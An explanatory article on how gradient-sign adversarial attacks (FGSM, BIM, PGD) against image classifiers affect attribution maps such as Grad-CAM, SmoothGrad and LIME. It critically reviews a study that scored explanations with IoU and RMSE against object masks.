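# How FGSM and iterative attacks affect explanations, and what explanation-stability metrics can show

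## Attribution maps and the gradient-sign attacks

In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) altered images too slightly for a person to notice. This cut an image classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73% with one method and to 45.50% with another, but two scores for the explanations of its decisions hardly changed.

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as lion or container ship. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose rules come from training rather than from a programmer, so people who rely on them often want to know why an image received its class. The usual explanation is an *attribution map*, an array that scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to one class output. An *adversarial attack* changes an image slightly to make the classifier err. The two attacks discussed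 here are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM).

Whether we should expect an attack that changes a decision to change its explanation too depends on how the attacks and the attribution maps work. Both attacks and four of the five attribution methods below use the same kind of calculation, the derivative of a quantity inside the network with respect to the network's input or an intermediate layer.

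### Class scores, loss and gradient

For the network, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). From this list x the network computes one *class score* z_k for each class k. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

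p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. For an image x with true class y, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

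A higher loss does not always mean a wrong prediction, as an example from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, shows. They altered an image from class 4 of ten in two ways. In the first version, class 4 scored 1.438 and its nearest rival, class 6, scored 1.036. The probabilities were 30.25% and 20.24%, and the prediction was still right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, class 4 scored 2.864 and class 6 scored 3.367, giving probabilities of 34.74% and 57.45%. The loss was lower, at 1.057, but the prediction was wrong. The prediction depends on the *classification margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. Class 4 led class 6 by 0.40 in the first version and trailed it by 0.50 in the second.

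The last ingredient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. It is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone changes. A procedure called backpropagation delivers all of them in a single backward pass through the network. In training, engineers hold the images fixed and differentiate with respect to the network's weights. Attacks and attribution maps hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the loss in terms of the class scores:

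∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

A step along ∇ₓJ pushes the true class's score down and the other classes' scores up, with the most weight on whichever other class already has the highest probability.

### FGSM as the best single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from the simplest possible model, a linear score s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b with one weight wᵢ for each input number. Suppose an attacker may add a change ηᵢ to each input number, subject to the rule that no single change exceeds ε in size. This ε is the *perturbation budget*. The score then moves by

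Σ wᵢηᵢ

and the attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible. Because the budget limits each input number separately, the attacker can treat each term of the sum separately. The term wᵢηᵢ can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The best change is therefore +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The total gain is ε Σ|wᵢ|, or εmn for n inputs with an average weight size of m. (The sign function appears only because of the form of the budget. If the rule limited the overall Euclidean length of the change, the best direction would be w itself.)

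The gain grows with the number of inputs while the change to any one of them stays at ε. Take 150,528 inputs, let every weight have size 0.001, and let ε = 0.025, which is about six of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. If every sign lines up with its weight, the score moves by

0.025 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3.8

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. The expected movement is zero, and its typical size is 0.025 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.01. Taking the signs from the gradient has nearly 400 times the effect, even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

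Suppose that s is one class's lead over its only rival and that the classifier gives the leading class a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.9. An aligned change of 3.8 can reverse the lead and reduce that probability to about 31%, whereas random signs would typically change it by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

A deep network is not linear, but one can approximate its loss near the image by a linear function, J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σ ηᵢ · ∂J/∂xᵢ. The slopes now play the part of the weights, and the same argument gives the FGSM formula:

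x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker runs the image through the network once, runs backpropagation once, and changes every input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. In a photo of an animal against the sky, the sky's pixel values change by as much as the animal's. FGSM discards the sizes of the gradients, which several of the attribution methods below display.

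For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They defended this large budget on the ground that the digits are almost purely black and white. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After training on images with random ±ε noise, the deeper network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images.

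They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, an inference that has not held up well. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied piecewise-linear networks and computed exactly where the linear pieces meet along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line and found an average deviation of more than 250%. FGSM is still the best step for the linear approximation, but the approximation is poor over the length of that step. Presumably the attack often works anyway because it only needs the sum over all pixels to be large, which can happen even when many individual slopes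 are wrong.

### BIM and what curvature adds

If the gradient changes along the way, the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute it again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image, X₀ = x, and repeats

X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y)) )

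In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then clips the result. Clipping lowers any value above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε, raises any value below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε, and keeps every value within the valid pixel range. Because xᵢ is always the value in the original image, no pixel value ends up more than ε from where it started, however many rounds there are.

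Kurakin and colleagues used a step of one grey level out of 255 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the perturbation budget in grey levels. A budget of 8 gets 10 steps, and a budget of 16 gets 20. A pixel can reach the edge of its budget in ε steps, so the few extra steps allow for pixels that change direction.

BIM has no advantage over a full FGSM step on a linear score. The gradient is w at every point, so every round moves each pixel in the same direction. After T rounds the total change is sign(w) times Tα or ε, whichever is smaller. Once Tα reaches ε, the result is identical to the FGSM image but has taken T gradient computations instead of one. The same holds for two-class logistic regression, because the loss rises steadily as a single linear score falls. With three or more classes, the loss curves in a way that can change the gradient's signs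 even if every class score is linear, because the probabilities p_i in the gradient formula shift as the image changes. In every case, BIM can beat a full FGSM step only if the sign of some slope changes within the budget, which requires curvature.

An invented example with a single pixel shows how BIM can raise the loss more than FGSM. Suppose the loss rises by t − 4t² when the pixel value changes by t, and ε = 0.2. The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM goes straight to t = 0.2, past the peak at t = 0.125, and the loss rises by 0.04. BIM with steps of 0.05 climbs to 0.15, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15. At both points the loss has risen by 0.06. In a real network, the slope for one pixel can also change sign because other pixels have changed.

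Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 grey levels. Raising the budget to as much as 32 made little further difference. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero as the noise made the images unrecognisable even to people. BIM produced more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48. Recomputing the gradient thus strengthened the attack more than lengthening a single step did, as one would expect if the loss is strongly curved. Such curvature also makes many attribution maps unstable, because those maps consist of gradients, which change with the input where the loss is curved.

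### PGD and the attacks that count as adequate

Most later work uses the term projected gradient descent (PGD) rather than BIM. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed point, which for a per-pixel budget is the clipping just described. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, called the multi-step form of FGSM "essentially projected gradient descent" and restarted it from many random points within the budget. The attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) implements the random start by adding uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image before computing the first gradient. This start is the practical difference from BIM, though *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that people often treat the two as the same method. The difference matters for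 work on explanations because PGD's attacked image changes with the random seed, while BIM produces the same image every time.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at distinct points with very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. For some years, a PGD test was the usual evidence that a classifier was robust.

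Croce and Hein found several ways in which that test can fail. With a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off, often below what the attack could reach, so more iterations add little. With the cross-entropy loss, both parts of the gradient formula shrink towards zero when p_y is very close to 1, and computer arithmetic may round them to exactly zero, leaving the attack without a direction. On one published defence, almost every slope vanished in this way, and dividing the class scores by a constant, which changes no predictions, made the attack far more effective. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with a loss that compares the true class directly with its strongest rival. An adaptive step size lowered each figure by about one more point. The original BIM uses both a fixed step and the cross-entropy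 loss.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier's outputs without using gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack almost always gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

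AutoAttack still had roughly that standing in 2025 and 2026. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted. AutoAttack can be only modestly stronger than a long PGD run. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), four robust ImageNet classifiers were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255. Even AutoAttack may be inadequate for defences built in unusual ways. A 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), calls for attacks designed against the particular defence, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each one has converged.

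Choosing an attack known to be strong is also not quite enough, because its implementation matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks. The self-adjusting version of PGD was among the best, but on small images its score for how close it came to the best attack found fell from 90.9% in one software library to 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss often account for such gaps.

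FGSM and BIM remain in use as baselines. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) includes both alongside PGD and AutoAttack. They are acceptable for producing misclassified images for a study of explanations. But a classifier's accuracy after any attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst perturbation within the same budget, and for FGSM or a short BIM run that bound may be very loose.

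### Five ways to compute an attribution map

Every attribution method needs a trained network, an image and a class. Call that class c.

The simplest attribution map is the gradient of the class score with respect to each input value, ∂z_c/∂xᵢ. Like the gradient in FGSM, it takes one backward pass, but it starts from a single class score instead of the loss. Software usually merges the gradients for a pixel's three colour channels into one value, for example by keeping the largest in absolute value. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. These maps tend to look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients.

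SmoothGrad averages away the speckle in a gradient map. It makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes the plain gradient map for each copy, and takes the mean. The result differs from the plain gradient only to the extent that the class score is curved, because a linear score would give the same map for every copy.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. One chooses a baseline image x′, often plain black, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual image:

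IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

Here F is the output for class c. Because of the factor in front, a pixel with the same value as in the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope. The method also satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the attributions in a map sum to the class score or to its difference from a baseline. For integrated gradients the sum is F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, summing the integrands over all pixels gives the rate at which F changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change in F. None of the other four methods guarantees completeness for a general network.

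In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 1,000 points on the path. A common method is to add points until the attributions sum to roughly the right total. Sotoudeh and Thakur used a technique that computes the integral exactly to test this method on three small networks, and found average errors of about 25% for two and 45% for the third. Individual attributions can therefore have large errors even when their total is about right. They also found that a better summation rule reached the same accuracy with fewer points, about 92 instead of 137 on the smallest network.

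Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on the output of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. This output is a stack of *feature maps*, small grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of z_c with respect to every cell of every feature map and averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map. It then adds the maps together using those weights. The original method sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions counting in favour of the class remain. The result has the same resolution as the layer. For example, a network that halves the height and width of the image five times turns 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Software then stretches these 49 values smoothly over the picture, so the heat maps in publications look finer but contain no more information.

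LIME is the only one of the five methods that uses no gradients. It runs the network on many altered versions of the image, which Nur and Sadat describe as noisy copies. The usual implementation for images, however, divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and blanks out random selections of them. LIME records the network's output for class c on each version. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution.

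| Method | Resolution | Random part | Settings that alter the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Single pixels | None | How colour values merge |
| SmoothGrad | Single pixels | The added noise | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | Single pixels | None with a fixed baseline | Baseline, number of points |
| Grad-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer, often 7 × 7 | None | Layer |
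| LIME | Superpixels | The selections of blanked patches | Division into patches, number of versions, weighting |

SmoothGrad and LIME give somewhat different maps each time they are run on the same unaltered image, so part of any difference between their maps of a clean image and an attacked one is not caused by the attack. A comparison also means little if the two maps were made with different settings.

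### The explained class

All five methods require a choice of class c, called the *explained class*, and each map explains only that class's score. One can compute maps for both "lion" and "race car" from the same photograph, and both are legitimate whatever class the network predicted.

When an unaltered image is correctly classified, the true and predicted classes are the same, so there is no need to choose between them when computing an attribution map. After a successful attack they differ. A map for either class shows which pixels that class's score depends on, but neither map fully explains why one class overtook the other. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the true class, class 4, had a higher score in the image that fooled the network (2.864) than in the one that didn't (1.438). A map for class 4 would explain that score but not the still higher score of class 6, which determined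 the prediction. Explaining why class 6 overtook class 4 would require a map for the margin z_6 − z_4, whose plain gradient is the gradient for class 6 minus the gradient for class 4.

An attribution map can explain either the class score or the probability after softmax. The gradient of the probability is p_c(∇ₓz_c − Σ_j p_j ∇ₓz_j), which includes the gradients of the other classes' scores and shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain. Nur and Sadat describe Grad-CAM as starting from the score before softmax, which is the usual practice.

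Many implementations of Grad-CAM explain the highest-scoring class when the user does not name one. If an attack changes which class scores highest, the explained class can change without any notice. The maps from before and after the attack may therefore explain the scores for different classes, and readers cannot tell unless the study states which class it used for each map.

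## An experiment with FGSM, BIM and three explanation methods

Nur and Sadat marked where the object was in each of 189 photographs, computed attribution maps before and after an attack, and scored how well every map matched the marked object. They compared the maps with the marked object instead of with each other because the map of a clean image may itself be inaccurate, and they wanted a reference that did not depend on the network.

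### Images, network and object masks

Nur and Sadat took their images from a subset of ImageNet's validation set with five images per class. They used classes 0 to 40 and 80 to 120, a total of 82 classes and 410 images. They skipped classes 41 to 79 because those contain snakes and lizards, which they found "emotionally depressing to handle manually". Related classes have nearby numbers in ImageNet, so all 82 classes are animals and nearly half are birds.

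The reference for each picture was an *object mask*, the set of pixels marked as belonging to the labelled object. The researchers made the masks with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects in images. They discarded greyscale pictures and pictures with several instances of the object, then kept only those for which SAM's outline looked clear and accurate. That left 189 pictures, fewer than half. The selection favours photographs of a single, well-outlined animal, so the results may not apply to cluttered scenes.

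The experiment used EfficientNetV2B0, a pretrained convolutional network with 7.2 million parameters from the TensorFlow library, partly because explanation methods worked better on it than on other pretrained networks. Its accuracy is 78.7% on the full ImageNet validation set. It did better on the selected pictures, getting 170 of 189 right (89.9%), presumably because the selection had removed many of the hard ones.

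Both attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. The perturbation budget was 2.5% of the pixel range, about 6.4 of 255 grey levels, and BIM took ten steps. The network still classified 111 pictures correctly after FGSM and 86 after BIM. If neither attack turned a wrong prediction into a right one, FGSM overturned 59 correct predictions and BIM 84.

Nur and Sadat then computed Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME maps for the clean and attacked images. They describe the maps for the attacked images as explanations "for the predictions of the adversarial images", which suggests that when an attack changed the prediction, the maps explained the new class. They kept the top 15% of pixels in each map as the explanation.

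### IoU and RMSE

Two scores compare the explanation with the object mask. Let Y be the object mask and Ŷ the explanation, both for an image of n × n pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = pixels(Y ∩ Ŷ) / pixels(Y ∪ Ŷ)

It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not touch. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared pixel difference:

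RMSE = √( (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Yᵢⱼ − Ŷᵢⱼ)² )

A lower RMSE means a better match. If both masks contain only zeros and ones, the squared difference is 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so RMSE is the square root of the share of pixels on which they disagree.

In an invented image of 10 × 10 pixels, the object covers 20 pixels and the explanation highlights 15, 8 of them on the object. Together the two masks cover 27 pixels, so IoU is 8/27, or 29.6%. They differ on 19 pixels (12 of the object and 7 of the background), so RMSE is √0.19 ≈ 0.436. If an attack moves one of the 8 shared pixels off the object, IoU falls to 7/28, or 25%, and RMSE rises to √0.21 ≈ 0.458. If the attack moves that pixel to another part of the object instead, neither score changes.

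### Small changes in one direction

| | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, of 189 | 170 (89.94%) | 111 (58.73%) | 86 (45.50%) |
| Grad-CAM, mean IoU | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| SmoothGrad, mean IoU | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |
| LIME, mean IoU | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |

RMSE rose slightly for all three methods under both attacks, and for each method it was higher after BIM than after FGSM.

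Nur and Sadat called the changes in both scores negligible and suggested that the scores "may not be sensitive enough to detect the presence of adversarial perturbations". They were right not to conclude that the explanations were robust, but their experiment could not test their suggestion either. Showing that a score misses a change in the maps requires separate evidence that the maps changed, and both scores measure only how well the maps match the object.

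"Negligible" describes the size of the changes fairly well, but all twelve values measured after an attack (three methods, two attacks and two scores) are worse than their clean counterparts. BIM, which fooled the network more often, also gave a worse score than FGSM in five of six comparisons. The exception is LIME's IoU, which was 24.57% after FGSM and 24.63% after BIM.

If the scores had only fluctuated randomly, about half of the twelve should have improved. But this is much weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be, because all twelve scores come from the same photographs, IoU and RMSE describe the same explanations, and both attacks follow the gradient of the same loss. Nur and Sadat report no spread or significance test. SmoothGrad and LIME are partly random, so a shift of 0.2 percentage points in their mean IoU could come from a different random seed.

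That doubt does not apply to Grad-CAM, which has no random part. Its mean IoU fell by 1.91 points under BIM, about 5.5% of the clean value, and the attack must have caused the fall for these 189 pictures. It is uncertain whether other pictures would show a similar fall. Averaging pictures whose predictions changed with those whose predictions held also makes it hard to tell how the attack affected either group.

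SmoothGrad had the lowest IoU and the lowest RMSE of the three methods, so it matched the object worst by the first measure and best by the second. This is unlikely if every explanation covers 15% of the picture. With the size fixed, each pixel that moves off the object lowers IoU and raises RMSE, so both scores must rank the methods in the same order for any single picture. Averaging over many pictures could change the order, but it seems more likely that SmoothGrad's explanations covered less than 15%, or that Nur and Sadat computed RMSE without applying the cut-off to the maps. In either case, it would be unwise to use RMSE to compare the methods with each other. Comparisons between clean and attacked maps of the same method are less affected.

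Clean IoU values between 20% and 35% are not unusual for explanation methods. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) compares several kinds of attribution map with object masks on four image collections and describes the maps as inconsistent and often incomplete.

### The strength of the attack

BIM roughly halved the number of pictures the network classified correctly. A ten-step attack with a budget of 6.4 grey levels would normally leave an undefended network with far fewer correct classifications.

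In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) ran an attack similar to Nur and Sadat's on six networks they had adapted to detect bone fractures in X-rays. They used PGD with ten steps of one grey level each and a budget of 4 grey levels. The network with ordinary ImageNet training fell from 93.48% accuracy to 0%, while the five originally trained to resist attacks kept accuracies between 69% and 87%. The comparison is rough because the task had only two classes and used X-rays, but both attacks took the same number of steps and this one had a smaller budget.

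The early ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues suggest the same. A single FGSM step of 2 grey levels damaged Inception v3 about as much as BIM with 6.4 grey levels damaged EfficientNetV2B0.

The paper gives neither BIM's step size nor the scale of the network's input, and either could explain the weak result. In ten steps, BIM can reach a budget of 6.4 if each step is one grey level, but it can move a pixel by at most one grey level if each step is a tenth of that.

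TensorFlow's version of EfficientNetV2 accepts pixel values from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1, depending on a setting. An ε of 0.025 equals 6.4 grey levels only on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 3.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a fortieth of a grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. A change that small is very unlikely to have fooled the network so often. EfficientNetV2B0 may also be harder to fool than the older networks, though probably not by this much.

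The weakness matters for the explanation scores because it left Nur and Sadat with few changed decisions to study. Under FGSM, well over half of the pictures kept their correct class, so their predictions gave no reason to expect a large change in their maps. A properly tuned BIM attack with the same budget would probably have changed nearly all of the 170 correct predictions, but these data cannot show whether the scores would then have moved more.

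### Maps that look the same

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, had already tried FGSM, BIM and a third attack on ImageNet pictures, using a different network, VGG16. They computed maps for the predicted class before and after each attack and compared them by eye. For every existing saliency method they tried, the two maps looked the same.

They did not see this as a strength, because they thought a map should differ when the network's decision differs. They proposed a variant that computes one map for each of two classes, divides each map by its total, subtracts one from the other and keeps only the positive values. They computed the underlying maps with guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that drops negative gradients during the backward pass. For a clean picture of a sheepdog, the new map highlighted the dog's head, and for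 the attacked versions it highlighted the background and parts of the body.

Judging by eye can miss large differences in value between maps, because software usually rescales each map before displaying it. In another measurement, they compared the guided-backpropagation maps for two classes in photographs that contained several labelled objects. The non-zero pixels were in almost the same places, but the average values differed by as much as 80%.

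*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) presents a classifier trained to withstand perturbations and includes a more recent visual comparison. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.15, Grad-CAM's most highlighted region stayed on roughly the same part of each object, even though accuracy fell. The region began to drift at 0.20 for a sail, a dome and a piano, and at 0.25 it drifted in every picture shown. If these budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is twice Nur and Sadat's. The comparison covers only a handful of pictures and an unusually robust network, so we can learn little from it about ordinary classifiers.

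These comparisons don't show how much the choice of explained class affects the result. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) avoids this ambiguity by showing separate maps for the correct class and the wrongly predicted class, for both the clean image and a version attacked with PGD.

### Measured differences between clean and attacked maps

Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured the change in the maps directly in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people from photographs of their faces, generated FGSM images with one of the networks, ResNet50, and ran all five on them. They compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), a score based on local brightness, contrast and pattern. They converted SSIM into a dissimilarity score that is 0 for identical maps and 1 for completely dissimilar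 ones, and averaged it over the test set.

ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps changed more under attack than VGG16's, and its accuracy also fell more. The mean dissimilarity between clean and attacked maps was 0.128 at ε = 0.01 and 0.292 at ε = 0.1 for ResNet50, compared with 0.099 and 0.127 for VGG16. Without image preprocessing, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 90.54% to 70.60% at ε = 0.1, while VGG16's fell from 91.89% to 89.86%.

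At the smallest budget, ε = 0.01, ResNet50's accuracy did not fall (it rose slightly, to 91.89%), yet its maps had already undergone more than 40% of the change they would show at ε = 0.1. For VGG16 the share was nearly 80%. These figures count against Chakraborty and colleagues' view that the networks fail because the maps shift. A good part of the measured change therefore has nothing to do with wrong predictions, and random noise of the same size might produce a similar amount. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues deliberately used perturbations that change the map but not the prediction.

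The most useful experiment for interpreting Nur and Sadat's result comes from Aalborg University, because it includes both kinds of comparison on the same pictures. In *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2022) recorded where people looked in 100 ImageNet pictures from ten classes and turned the recordings into heat maps. They attacked a ResNet-50 network with FGSM and computed explanation maps with Grad-CAM, RISE and their own method, SIDU. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and records the effect on the network's output. SIDU builds masks from the last convolutional layer and weights them without using gradients.

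One of their scores was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put all the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the mean values, with the attack at ε = 0.1:

| Method | Clean map and human gaze | Attacked map and human gaze | Attacked map and clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
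| SIDU | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The attack had little effect on how well the maps matched human gaze. Grad-CAM and SIDU lost about 0.05 each, and RISE gained slightly. But the maps themselves changed a great deal, since Grad-CAM's attacked maps correlated with its clean maps at only 0.41. Both results are possible because two maps can each weakly resemble human gaze without much resembling each other.

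Comparing a map with an object mask by IoU or RMSE is the same kind of comparison as comparing it with human gaze, so nearly constant values are poor evidence that the maps themselves stayed the same. Two differences call for some caution in applying this to Nur and Sadat's experiment. The Aalborg perturbation budget was four times as large, so Nur and Sadat's maps may have changed less. RISE also hides random regions, so part of the low correlation between its clean and attacked maps may not come from the attack. This second caveat doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which doesn't use random masks.

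Muddamsetty and colleagues concluded that SIDU is more robust to adversarial noise than Grad-CAM or RISE. *Performance evaluation of Explainable AI methods against adversarial noise*, a student paper by Fenoy and Ciontos from the same university, offers a reason. FGSM is built from gradients, so it would be expected to disturb Grad-CAM, which uses them, more than SIDU, which doesn't. This is plausible but does not fit the other results well. RISE uses no gradients either, yet its maps for attacked images agreed least with its maps for clean ones. In Nur and Sadat's tables, the IoU of SmoothGrad, which is computed entirely from gradients, changed almost as little as LIME's.

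Fenoy and Ciontos also co-wrote the journal paper. Both papers describe 100 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, eye-tracking and FGSM at the same three budgets, but their results are very different. In the student paper, Grad-CAM's correlation with human gaze dropped from 0.20 to −0.11 at the smallest budget, ε = 0.007, which is less than 2 grey levels. In the journal paper, it dropped from 0.27 to 0.25 at that budget. At ε = 0.1, the correlation between Grad-CAM's maps for clean and attacked images was −0.04 in the student paper and 0.41 in the journal paper.

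In the student paper's results, a barely visible attack destroys the Grad-CAM map, but in the journal paper's results, the map's agreement with human gaze hardly drops. The difference presumably comes from the implementation, such as the network, the chosen layer or the explained class.

The newer fracture study by Najafi and colleagues combines attacks with attribution maps. They scored maps against fracture points marked by orthopaedic surgeons, but they report no such scores for attacked X-rays. They say only that, under attack, robust networks often kept their focus on the important anatomy, while the attention of a non-robust network shifted or became erratic.

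## What an unchanged map can mean

Nur and Sadat compared each map with an object mask, and Muddamsetty and colleagues also compared clean maps with attacked ones. These comparisons measure different properties, and neither shows whether a map reflects what the network's output depends on or whether it would look different for another class.

### Four properties of an attribution map

Write M(x, c) for the map that a method computes for image x and explained class c.

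- *Localisation* is how well M(x, c) coincides with the object mask. IoU measures it. So does the pointing game, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used to check whether a map's highest value lies on the object.
- *Stability* is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. Measuring it means comparing M(x, c) with M(x′, c), where x′ is the altered image.
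- *Faithfulness* is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Measuring it means altering parts of the image and running the network again. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.
- *Sensitivity to the explained class* is how much M(x, c) differs from M(x, d), the map for another class d on the same image.

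Comparing a map with an object mask measures only localisation, so it can miss a shift in the highlighted region from one part of the object to another. Comparing the clean map with the attacked map measures stability and would detect that shift, but it would give a perfect score if both maps highlighted the same patch of grass instead of the object.

Artificial examples show that each property can hold without the other three. A program that outlines the dog with a separate tool and highlights a random piece of the outline on each run has good localisation but none of the other properties. A program that always highlights the top left corner is perfectly stable. A third program scrambles the class number and all the pixel values into a single number, which determines the location it highlights. Its map is different for each class, but also moves with any change to the image.

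A map can be faithful to a network without marking the object, distinguishing between classes or being stable. For example, a network might tell boats from cars by a single number s, the value of the brighter of two pixels in the water. Its score for "boat" is s and its score for "car" is −s. A map of absolute gradients is 1 at the brighter pixel and 0 everywhere else, so it marks exactly the pixel that the output depends on. But that pixel is not on the boat, and the map is the same for both classes. If the two pixels are almost equally bright, a tiny change to the image can make the other one brighter and move the whole map to it.

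*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes a map from the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's output, roughly the pattern that accounts for the most variation in it. The calculation uses no class score, so the map is the same for every class. Its localisation error on VGG-16 was 47.67%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM, though the two figures may not come from the same pictures. On two pictures attacked with DeepFool, which looks for a very small change that alters the prediction, the map stayed almost identical and still covered the object. The map is localised and, on those two pictures, stable, but it cannot show why one class scored higher than another.

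### Maps for two classes on one image

Many methods that do use a class score are not very sensitive to the class either. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed maps for the two highest-scoring classes on the same correctly classified photographs. They measured *top-k overlap*, the share of the k most important pixels that two maps have in common, with k set to 5% of the image. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

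Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201 when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, but failed when they used the final normalisation layer instead.

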